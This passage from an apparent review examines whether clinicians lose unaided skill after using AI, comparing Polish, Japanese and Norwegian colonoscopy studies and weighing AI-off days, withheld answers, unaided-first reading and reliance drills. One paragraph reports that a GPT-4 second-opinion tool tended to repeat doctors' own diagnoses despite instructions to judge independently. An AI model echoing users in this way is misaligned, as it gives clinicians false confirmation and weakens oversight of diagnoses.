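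There is little direct evidence on whether people notice a decline in their own skill after working with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered questions from the US law-school admission test with a chatbot's help. They scored about 3 points above the baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. They misjudged their performance with help, but this doesn't show that they would miss a decline in their own skill. Maier and colleagues cite a more relevant study by Bastani and colleagues, in which school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse in a later exam and did not recognise the decline.

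A manager who judges analysts by their AI-assisted reports would probably overestimate how well they work without AI. When Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle stage of their experiment to predict unaided performance at the end, they overestimated the people who had used AI by 0.22 correct placements per minute and underestimated the others by 0.15.

None of these tests involved experienced professionals who had used AI for months, so Macnamara and colleagues' argument is still a hypothesis, though a good one. Their argument is also a reason to doubt surveys that ask clinicians whether their skills have declined.

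Maier and colleagues tried to make people aware of what they were delegating to the AI without taking it away. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Averaged across the groups, those who saw the messages solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for other AI users, though the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. They were no better at predicting their own scores. The messages seem to have worked by breaking the habit of requesting full answers. After requesting one, people requested the next one 56% of the time with the messages and 70% without them.

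### What this predicts for AI-off sessions

| Process | When it starts | Performance during an AI-off session | Expected effect of repeated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Over weeks without practice | Poor throughout, and worse after a longer period with AI | Restores the skill if people practise it often enough |
| Less searching | As soon as people expect help | Normal, unless the habit carries over | Little lasting change once the AI is back on |
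| Giving up sooner | Within 10–15 minutes of using AI | Worst at the start and on hard cases | Unknown, because nobody has measured recovery |
| Not noticing decline | Whenever the AI's help hides a weakness | No direct effect | Corrects people's self-assessment if they see their scores |

AI-off sessions are best suited to countering decay. If each session fully restored a cognitive skill, the curve above implies that people would lose about 10% of *A* between weekly sessions and 35% between monthly ones. A single day without AI probably would not restore the skill fully.

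Reduced searching is much harder to correct with AI-off days. People search less because they expect help, and that expectation returns with the AI, so the problem could persist however many AI-off days they have. The gauge-monitoring experiments are a partial exception, but the benefit soon faded, and a larger study failed to reproduce it. A hospital could run AI-off days for a year and see excellent unaided scores, yet its doctors could still miss whatever the software misses when they use it.

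How a doctor's performance changes during an AI-off session could help to distinguish skill decay from lost persistence. A doctor whose skill had decayed should do about as badly in the last hour of an AI-off day as in the first, apart from any benefit of practice. A doctor who had merely got used to quick answers should improve during the day and do worst on slow, difficult cases. If persistence takes an hour or more to recover, very short AI-off sessions would be a poor choice for work with real patients, because the doctor would see all of them before recovering.

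## Colonoscopy: what doctors found when the AI was switched off

Researchers in Poland, Japan and Norway have each studied how well doctors find bowel growths without AI after they have started using computer-aided detection (CADe). The Polish doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than before, while the Japanese and Norwegian doctors showed no clear decline. All three studies looked at routine colonoscopies, so their results are more useful to a hospital than those of experiments with puzzles or video clips. But none had a comparison group of doctors who never used the AI.

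The Polish and Japanese teams measured the *adenoma detection rate* (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The Norwegian team used *PDR-5*, the share in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, and only some polyps are adenomas.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2021 to March 2022 | January 2021 to December 2023 | November 2021 to June 2025 |
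| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | No novices; grouped by earlier ADR | 7 with 100–1,000 colonoscopies, 6 with more |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 unaided, 734 aided | 2,356 unaided, 2,356 aided | 3,274 unaided, 1,739 aided |
| Source of the unaided results | Before AI, then on AI-off days | Rooms without AI, while other rooms had it | Before AI, then after its removal |
| Measure | ADR | ADR | PDR-5 |
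| Unaided performance | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline over time | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

### Poland: a drop within three months

The four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but its true size could be small.

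In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%) on days with AI. This rate was 3 percentage points higher than on their days without AI and 3 points lower than before they had the software, but neither difference is statistically significant. Science in Poland's *Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy* gives the rate with AI as around 28%, which doesn't match the counts.

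Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, believes the drop is real. In *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025), an NPR report republished by Michigan Public, he suggested that doctors were "subconsciously waiting for the green box" that the software draws around a suspected polyp.

Johan Hulleman, who helped lead the mammogram experiment on searching less, doubted in the same NPR report that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London raised the same doubt in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The doctors in the study averaged only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies each, so a change of habit is easier to believe than a loss of skill.

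### Other explanations for the Polish drop

The drop could be due to different patients rather than any change in the doctors. Poland changed how it paid for bowel cancer screening in January 2022, just as the second half of the comparison began. Until then, a national cancer programme had funded screening colonoscopies, and the National Health Fund (NFZ) was supposed to take over. But screening was still missing from the list of programmes the NFZ covered when the Polish health ministry drafted a regulation dated 31 March (Ministerstwo Zdrowia, *Rozporządzenie Ministra Zdrowia zmieniające rozporządzenie w sprawie świadczeń gwarantowanych*, 2022). The ministry added it in the final regulation, issued on 24 June (Ministerstwo Zdrowia, 2022). In the Podlasie region, the NFZ's contracts with three hospitals began only on 1 November. The national screening programme was therefore in effect suspended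 during the three months when the doctors were getting used to the AI.

The study covered diagnostic colonoscopies, so neither group should have included people having routine screening. But a pause in screening could change who came for a diagnostic examination. Some people who would have gone for screening may have asked for a referral over a mild symptom instead, and the centres would have had free appointments for them. That might explain why the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 afterwards.

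Osmani suggested that this extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but if diagnostic appointments replaced screening ones, the doctors' total workload may hardly have changed.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 795 of the 1,382 later patients resembled the earlier ones, so that doctors working alone would still have found adenomas in 28.4% of them. For the unaided average to fall to 22.4%, the rate among the remaining patients would have to be about 14%, half the original. A difference that large would require a marked shift in referrals.

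The differences the team measured don't explain the drop. Women made up 62% of patients who had unaided colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 55% of those who had them afterwards, according to Zhou. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised detection. The raw odds ratio for finding an adenoma after the AI arrived was 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. Adjusting for differences such as sex and age lowered it to 0.69, a slightly larger drop.

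Adjustment may still have missed something. Hulleman suspected the patients' ages, and the published model reports age only as under 60 or at least 60. Those categories are crude because the odds of finding a polyp keep rising with age, by about 17% for every five years in the Norwegian data. A group of 62-year-olds and a group of 78-year-olds would therefore differ a lot. Romańczyk told Science in Poland that the team couldn't follow the doctors further to see whether detection recovered, because the groups of patients referred for the test had changed. That change may have begun during the study.

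The results on AI days also give this explanation some support. CADe usually raises detection. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which it did. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with the software than before it arrived. A change in patients would lower the rate on both kinds of day. Less careful searching could too, but only if doctors searched less carefully every day, with or without the software, and the software made up for only part of the loss.

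Among patients in whom doctors found any adenomas, the average number found was 1.91 before the AI and 1.92 afterwards, according to The Hospitalist. If doctors had become less attentive, they should have missed second and third adenomas too. In a simple model where they became equally likely to miss any adenoma, and the share of patients with each further adenoma shrinks by a constant factor, the fall in ADR would have lowered the average to about 1.6. The unchanged average fits better with fewer patients having adenomas, although doctors could also have produced it by searching normally in most patients and hurrying through a few.

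Regression to the mean may explain why detection fell more at centres that had started with higher rates, a finding that surprised the researchers. Budzyń and Romańczyk reported it in an interview with GI & Hepatology News, carried by The Hospitalist, and took it as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But a centre with an unusually good three months has probably had some luck, and its next three months will tend to be closer to its long-run rate. Luck is a poor explanation for the overall drop, because detection fell at all four centres, and some would normally have been unlucky at first and then improved.

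Results for individual doctors don't help much either. Each doctor did an average of 42 unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 34 afterwards, so the change in one doctor's detection rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Zhou also objects that the study did not report withdrawal times, which are how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera back out. Shorter times after the AI arrived would have pointed to a busier schedule or less careful searching, while unchanged times would have made a change in patients more likely. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether the researchers had randomised all the later unaided patients to an AI-off day. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London noted in the Science Media Centre's collection of comments that the endoscopy department underwent major changes midway through the study.

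It is also unclear how much the drop mattered to patients. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the AI was introduced (0.063) as before (0.062). Advanced adenomas are larger or more abnormal than other adenomas and more likely to become cancer. Doctors found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 afterwards. But the study was too small to show that detection of dangerous growths had not fallen. The confidence interval for the change in advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy extends about 0.03 in each direction, so it includes a fall of nearly half.

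In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori accepted that the ADR might also understate any deskilling. It leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and take more mental effort to detect. They agreed with Levartovsky and Kopylov that any deskilling could be worse for these lesions, and called for trials to test this.

The reply also raises the possibility that trials of CADe exaggerate its benefit. If using the software makes doctors worse without it, a trial in which the same doctors work both ways will have this problem, because patients in the control group are treated by doctors whose unaided performance has declined. The Polish figures show how this could happen, since the doctors did better on AI days than on their unaided days, but no better than before the software arrived.

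A change in the patients seems at least as likely an explanation as a change in the doctors. In their reply, the authors wrote that new trials should pay close attention to the control conditions and to how skills change over time.

### Japan: no decline over three years

A Japanese hospital put CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms with and without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed the results for three years in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). They excluded 13,245 of the 18,962 patients, for reasons such as inflammatory bowel disease, known polyps or a novice examiner. They then matched similar patients from the two kinds of room, which left 2,356 in each group.

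The team tracked detection with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a running total that shows whether someone is doing better or worse than a reference rate. In its simplest form, the total after *n* colonoscopies is:

*S*ₙ = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *p*)

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma in patient *i* and 0 if not, and *p* is the reference rate. With a reference rate of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. The line stays roughly level while the doctor's detection rate is 25%, and rises when the rate is higher. If using CADe had made the doctors worse, the line for their unaided colonoscopies should have bent downwards over time.

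Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before CADe improved in the rooms without it, and those who had started below 25% showed no significant change there. The first result is more convincing because a group selected for high detection would normally be expected to slip back a little through regression to the mean.

Pedersen and colleagues, who ran the Norwegian trial, point out that the Japanese results are hard to interpret because doctors may improve over three years anyway. A doctor who gained 4 points from experience and lost 2 from relying on the software would still appear to improve. The hospital had no group of similar doctors without CADe to show how much improvement to expect. Matching the patients makes the two kinds of room comparable, but it doesn't solve this problem, because deskilling is a change in the same doctors over time.

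*Endoscopy* published both the study and an editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), which called the study the first robust evidence that long-term CADe use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong for a study of one hospital without a comparison group. The editorial acknowledges that the doctors all worked at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software.

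It also misreports the Polish study, saying the drop occurred "especially among less experienced endoscopists". All 19 endoscopists in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and Zhou gives their experience as 8 to 39 years. A hospital relying on this description might require AI-off sessions only for junior staff. In their reply to the letters, the Polish authors wrote that evidence on less experienced doctors remains scarce.

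*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a later letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas, highly abnormal adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without CADe. The rate of invasive cancer in those rooms was more than double the rate in rooms with CADe. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

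Invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so it seems unlikely that boxes on a screen made experienced doctors miss half of them. More probably, patients with more serious disease ended up in the rooms without CADe, despite the matching. That imbalance would undermine comparisons between the rooms. It would cast less doubt on the finding that unaided detection held up, unless the imbalance grew over the three years.

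### These doctors already had AI-off days

Even after the AI software was introduced, the Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies on days when it was switched off. That is far more unaided work than most people would take "periodic" to mean.

If the drop was real, it happened despite all that unaided work, and one AI-off day a month seems unlikely to do better. If it wasn't real, the study gives no reason to hold AI-off sessions. Even the Polish researchers attribute the drop to "continuous exposure to AI" in their reply, which obscures the fact that the exposure was intermittent by design.

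Detection might have fallen further without the AI-off days. The study can't rule this out, because none of its doctors used the software every day. The AI-off days were also ordinary work, with no feedback on missed polyps, so well-designed practice might do more. Both points are reasonable arguments for testing AI-off sessions, but neither is evidence that such sessions work.

The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their detection did not decline. Alternation is unlikely to explain the difference, since the Polish doctors alternated about as much, and the studies differ in too many other ways to identify the cause. The Polish doctors had AI on certain dates, while the Japanese doctors had it in certain rooms. The Polish study also covered the first three months with AI, and a temporary dip of that length might not be visible in a three-year trend.

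The Polish AI-off days did work as a measurement. Without them, the centres would have seen only a modest fall in their results with AI and could not have measured how the doctors performed alone.

### Norway: before, during and after

In the Norwegian trial, which had the clearest sequence, Pedersen and colleagues asked 13 endoscopists at three clinics to each do at least 100 colonoscopies without CADe, then at least 100 with it, then at least 100 without it again. Seven were inexperienced, meaning they had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other six had done more. The team expected the software to raise detection and hoped the improvement would last after its removal.

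| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% (216/678) | 39.5% (257/651) | 36.3% (173/476) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304/1,075) | 26.7% (291/1,088) | 27.2% (284/1,045) |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Their detection rate stayed above its starting level after it was switched off, but mostly because the mix of doctors had changed. Three of the seven did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the final phase, and doctors who had found more polyps from the start did most of the rest. Once the team adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03, which is practically no change.

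Even that figure may be too favourable. The inexperienced doctors' patients were older in the last phase (a median of 61, up from 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15%, down from 26%). Both differences make it easier to find a polyp. The team didn't adjust the odds ratio for them, because it left the trial phase out of its fuller model when the simple comparison was not significant. The result could therefore hide a small loss of skill, or a slower gain than these doctors would otherwise have made.

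Among the experienced doctors, the rate fell by 1.1 percentage points between the first and last phases. Patients under surveillance because of earlier polyps or cancer made up 11.4% of these doctors' cases in the first phase and 8.0% in the last. Doctors found polyps in about half of such patients and in about a quarter of those with symptoms, so the smaller share of surveillance patients could alone account for most of the drop.

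Pedersen and colleagues also report that six doctors had lower detection rates after the software's removal, five had higher rates and two were unchanged. They describe the six as "deskilled", but the samples are too small to support that. One of the six, an experienced doctor, found polyps in 11 of 95 patients at first and in 11 of 117 at the end. The differences between doctors were much larger than any average change. Before the trial introduced CADe, the experienced doctors' rates ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%.

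### What the Norwegian result rules out

"No significant change" leaves room for a substantial loss. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. We can turn the lower limit back into a detection rate:

1. A rate of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.283/0.717, or 0.395.
2. Multiplying by 0.76 gives odds of 0.300.
3. Odds of 0.300 correspond to a rate of 0.300/1.300, or 23.1%.

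The same steps with the upper limit give 30.6%. The Norwegian data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. They exclude a fall as steep as the main Polish estimate, since an odds ratio of 0.69 would have brought the Norwegian rate down to 21.4%. But the Polish estimate is also uncertain, and its range of 0.53 to 0.89 overlaps the Norwegian one. If the true effects were the same, a difference this large between the two ratios would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

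*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy, and Digital Pathology*, a review published in September 2026, calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent, citing one that found a decline and one that did not. The two studies' headline findings differ much more than their numbers do. Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies, so they did not come from rival teams.

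The two studies also differed in whether doctors still had access to the AI. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days and used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once the software is gone. That would make sense if doctors search less because they are used to waiting for a box, and drop the habit when the boxes stop appearing. The experienced doctors' final-phase colonoscopies took place on average about four months after their aided ones, so a loss that lasted only a few weeks might barely show. The Polish and Japanese arrangements are closer to what a hospital planning AI-off days would have, while the Norwegian trial is a better guide to the effects of losing the software for months.

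The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on CADe too little for its removal to affect them. It did not improve their detection while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to rely on it. Some of the doctors in the trial found its sound signal disturbing. The result is therefore weak evidence about doctors who do depend on such a tool.

The choice of measure could matter most. The starting rates in Norway and Poland (28.3% and 28.4%) are close only by coincidence, because they measure different things. ADR includes adenomas of any size, but a laboratory has to confirm that a growth is an adenoma. PDR-5 needs no laboratory, because the doctor estimates the size of the polyp by eye, and it excludes anything under 5 mm. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that PDR-5 is less well validated and that doctors judge size differently.

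Missing more tiny adenomas, but no more large ones, would therefore lower the ADR and barely change PDR-5. The Polish results somewhat fit this pattern, because fewer patients had any adenoma detected while the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same. Both studies could be right if doctors who get used to CADe start to miss very small growths but still see the larger ones. Deskilling would then be real, but it would probably matter less to patients than you would expect from a six-point drop in ADR.

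### Radiology and pathology

Comparable evidence from other specialties that read medical images is hard to find. For the October 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez looked for direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after they have used it, and found only the Polish colonoscopy study. Sánchez missed the Japanese and Norwegian studies, so may have missed some in radiology or pathology too. But the review gives no sign that much research exists on how radiologists or pathologists perform alone after months of routine AI use.

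The eye-tracking experiments with radiologists compared reading with and without AI over a short period, so they don't fill this gap. A radiologist who did well without AI in one of them might still get worse at unaided reading after a year of daily AI use.

Radiology should be an easier place to test whether doctors get worse at working unaided after using AI. Hulleman complained that nobody knows how many polyps the Polish patients really had. A hospital could avoid that problem by using archived mammograms from women whose later history shows whether they had cancer. The same radiologists could read one set of images unaided before the AI arrived and another, equally difficult set unaided several months later. Because the researchers would choose the images, a change in screening policy could not affect the comparison. Colleagues still working without AI could read the same sets to show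 how much performance changes without it.

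## Ways of arranging unaided work

The Polish centres switched the AI off for whole days because a trial required it. A hospital that wants its staff to work unaided for their own benefit can also withhold the AI on single cases, delay its answer, use old or simulated cases, or rehearse an AI breakdown.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | Feedback | Extra staff time | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
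| AI-off day | The department, by calendar or lottery | Little, unless someone audits the results | None, unless the AI saves time | Practice, and slow measurement |
| Randomly chosen unaided case | The software | The AI's answer afterwards, if the hospital reveals it | Little | Measurement, perhaps attention |
| Unaided-first reading | The software, on every case | The AI's answer, moments later | 1 to 1.5 minutes per case in one trial | Practice |
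| Archived or simulated case | A trainer, or the software | The known answer, at once | The whole session | Practice and measurement |
| Outage rehearsal | Managers or the IT department | A group debrief | Minutes to hours | Measuring whether a department can cope |

### Whole days and single cases

On an AI-off day, the department disables the tool for a room or a whole team. Staff work through their normal list of patients on their usual screens, without the AI's marks or suggestions.

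A weakness of scheduled AI-off days is that people can move patients around them. If a doctor knows that Thursday is the AI-off day, a difficult case can wait until Friday. That may be good for the patient, but it leaves the doctor practising on easy cases and distorts the results. An endoscopist who moved the patients most likely to have polyps would have a misleadingly low unaided detection rate. The Polish centres avoided this with automatic switching on random dates. A hospital could also draw the dates after patients have booked and tell nobody until the morning of each AI-off day.

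Staff can also turn to other AI tools when their usual one is withheld. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) warn in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* that people may get round tests of their reliance by using unmonitored AI systems from the internet. For example, a radiologist whose detection software is off isn't working unaided if they consult a chatbot on their phone.

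Withholding the AI from randomly chosen cases makes it harder to move patients between aided and unaided reading. The software waits until a scan has reached a radiologist, then hides its output on, say, one scan in twenty. The radiologist sees a notice that no AI result is available and writes the report alone. The hospital can keep the AI's answer hidden or reveal it before the report goes out. Revealing it protects the patient and gives the radiologist some feedback.

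Choosing the no-AI cases at random is better than letting clinicians pick them to fill a quota. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, by Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), proposes "manual proficiency quotas" and would use the no-AI cases as a baseline for spotting changes in both the clinician and the software. It borrows the idea from aviation, where airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good. Copying that rule would be safer for patients, but clinicians would practice and be scored only on easy work.

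Single unaided cases scattered through the day resemble the ten-minute manual spells in the cockpit experiments more closely than whole unaided days do, but one scan may be too short to restore anyone's attention. The method also works poorly with some tools. Software that sorts the reading queue by urgency influences the radiologist before the scan opens, so hiding its marks doesn't make the reading fully unaided.

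### Practice cases and outage rehearsals

Clinicians can practise on archived cases. A trainer picks scans whose outcome is known from later tests and removes any AI marks. The clinician reads each scan alone, commits to an answer and then sees the correct one, ideally with any missed area outlined. Twenty scans at three minutes each take an hour away from treating patients, but the clinician learns about the lesions they missed.

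Regular testing of this kind is unusual, and most clinicians face none after their final specialty exams. Ong and colleagues name the UK's diabetic retinopathy screening programme as one of the few places that regularly benchmark the people who grade images. In AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, suggests building AI tools that periodically test or coach their users instead of only producing answers.

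People may treat practice cases as a formality if nothing depends on the result. A tired doctor may click through them at the end of a shift or ask a chatbot. Attaching consequences to the score encourages people to take the cases seriously but gives them more reason to cheat. The mix of cases can also make scores misleading. If half the practice mammograms show cancer, readers will expect to find it, and their scores will be a poor measure of how carefully they search in a clinic where almost every image is normal.

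An outage rehearsal tests a whole department. Managers make the tool unavailable, staff see an error message, and the team has to work out who reads which scans, in what order, and what can wait. Afterwards they discuss what went wrong. At *Newsweek*'s AI Health Summit in New York, Tanner reported, Duke Health's chief health information officer, Eric Poon, gave a reason for holding one: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

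Ong and colleagues recommend unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI to check that people can work safely without it. They cite the reliance drills of Hunter and colleagues, which differ in that the AI stays on and deliberately gives wrong advice. Several precautions for those drills would also suit surprise breaks. A manager secretly picks a time that avoids emergencies, doctors can suspend the exercise if it becomes dangerous, and someone checks afterwards whether it harmed a patient. Where the risk is always too high, the drill should be run in a training environment.

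A rehearsal held on a quiet afternoon with extra staff will probably go well, but it only shows that people can find the backup procedure, not that a junior doctor can read a difficult scan alone at night. Rehearsals are also too rare to maintain anyone's skills.

### Answering before the AI does

Unaided-first reading leaves the AI on for every patient but delays its answer:

1. The clinician examines the case while the software hides its output.
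2. The clinician records a diagnosis, often with a confidence rating.
3. The software locks that answer and reveals its own.
4. The clinician keeps or changes the diagnosis, and only this final version affects the patient.

The psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus told AAMC, "Do the work first, consult AI second." Working in this order is the best-known form of *cognitive forcing*, designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. In other forms, people have to wait or say why the AI might be wrong. In their reply to the letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing as a possible way to restore critical thinking.

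The main argument for having people record their own judgment before seeing the AI's is that seeing a wrong answer first can badly mislead even experts. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A radiologist who has already written down a rating can at least compare it with the suggestion.

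Unaided-first reading also keeps much of the AI's benefit, because the clinician sees its answer before making any decision about the patient. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with the AI's help. The gain can be smaller in harder diagnostic work. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed difficult hormone disorders, then saw an AI's answer and tried again. When their first diagnosis was wrong and differed from the AI's, they corrected it between 35% and 47% of the time, but they also sometimes adopted the AI's mistakes.

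Answering before seeing the AI's output works only if the decision can wait. A radiologist can look at an X-ray again a minute later, but an endoscopist pulls the camera past each stretch of bowel once, so answering first would mean inspecting every stretch twice.

### Trials of answering first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors, who worked through written cases based on real patients. One group could use a customised GPT-4 from the start. The other group first answered using ordinary references such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the AI for a second opinion.

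| | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Doctors' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| The same doctors after seeing the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctors who used the AI from the start | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

Answering first therefore kept about two-thirds of the gain. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points against it. But the group that used the AI from the start did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

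The AI may have caused some of that difference by copying the doctors. Its instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both together. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% when it had not. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use, but this is easy to prevent by having the AI answer before it receives the doctor's diagnoses. Polyp detectors and similar image software never receive the doctor's opinion, so they don't have this problem.

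*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes instructions that make a chatbot ask whether the clinician would like to paste in an assessment before it starts its own analysis. The clinician can decline, so the question doesn't force anyone to think first, and a clinician who accepts gives the chatbot an assessment it could copy.

In a study by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before consulting the AI took about 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds longer when the team excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. Over twenty such cases, the extra time comes to between 19 and 31 minutes. It should be less in radiology, because most scans take less time to read than these cases did.

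In a newer trial, answering first did not protect people from a failing AI. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants the AI was 96% accurate, but it got 90% of the first ten recordings right, then 60%, 50% and finally none. Half answered before seeing the AI's verdict and could then change their minds, and half saw the verdict first.

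Accuracy after seeing the AI's verdict fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, 52% of final answers were right among people who had answered before seeing the verdict, about chance, compared with 65% among those who saw it first. Because the AI was wrong every time, each wrong answer agreed with it. People who had already formed their own opinion therefore ended up agreeing with the AI on 48% of recordings.

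The trial showed no sign that answering first helped, but it may not have made participants worse either. A rough calculation from the spread of scores gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for the 13-point gap. The last block was also unusual, because the team deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording.

Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's verdict, the accuracy of first answers stayed about the same throughout, but confidence in them fell. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and when asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed. Answering first offers little protection if people abandon their answers whenever a supposedly 96% accurate AI disagrees. Seeing regular scores for their first answers might have given these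 physicians a reason to keep them.

Results for other kinds of cognitive forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also describes a study in which three such designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of becoming violent. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users tend to find the most effective designs the most frustrating. If a hospital imposes one on every scan, staff will probably type anything into the required field just to move on.

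### Why the coming answer may weaken effort

People who know that the AI will check their answer have less reason to try hard. Suppose a careful first reading would be right 80% of the time and a hasty one 70%. If the AI then leads the clinician to correct nine out of ten mistakes, and never talks anyone out of a correct answer, the final accuracy is 98% after a careful reading and 97% after a hasty one. The extra care improves the first answer by ten points but the final answer by only one. If the AI leads people to correct only four mistakes in ten, which is closer to what Huang and colleagues found, final accuracy is 88% and 82%, so the extra care still adds six points.

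*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets out a similar argument for people who can accept the AI's answer straight away. In simplified form, someone accepts it when

*v*(*P*_H − *P*_AI) ≤ *c*

where *P*_H and *P*_AI are the chances that the person and the AI are right, *v* is the value of a correct answer and *c* is the cost of the effort. A person can rationally defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are, if working the answer out is too much trouble. Unaided-first reading stops people from skipping the work altogether, but it can't stop them from doing it badly.

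The mammogram experiment with eye tracking found this kind of slackening, so first answers may understate how well someone would do if they expected no AI help. Time pressure could also weaken the final step. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, people moved more than halfway towards the AI's estimate, and they moved further when they were short of time.

Combining the delay with randomly withheld answers would help a little. If clinicians knew that the AI's answer would be withheld entirely in one case in twenty, the benefit of a careful reading in the example above would rise from 1 point to about 1.5. Scoring clinicians' first answers would probably help more. *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for independent decisions. In a hospital, a monthly report comparing each doctor's first answers with the eventual diagnoses might serve the same purpose without paying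 anyone. However, it would tempt some doctors to consult another AI before answering.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first may help preserve diagnostic skill, even though it didn't improve accuracy in their trial. This is plausible, since the clinician practises on every case and can immediately compare their answer with the AI's. But the AI's answer may be wrong, so the clinician could also learn its mistakes. The single sessions in these trials can't show how skills change over a year.

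### Five recommendations from flight safety

Ong and colleagues, who include three flight-safety specialists from Lufthansa, combine several of these arrangements in a perspective article published in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026. They make five recommendations:

1. Benchmark clinicians, monitor how they perform without AI, and consider a minimum amount of unaided practice once AI is in routine use.
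2. Teach trainees to reason independently before introducing AI.
3. Define the minimum that clinicians should know about AI, including how it fails, and keep that knowledge up to date.
4. Run regular simulations in which the AI fails, with debriefs, and add surprise breaks where AI use is routine.
5. Make sure that clinicians understand what a tool is doing well enough to know when to stop using it.

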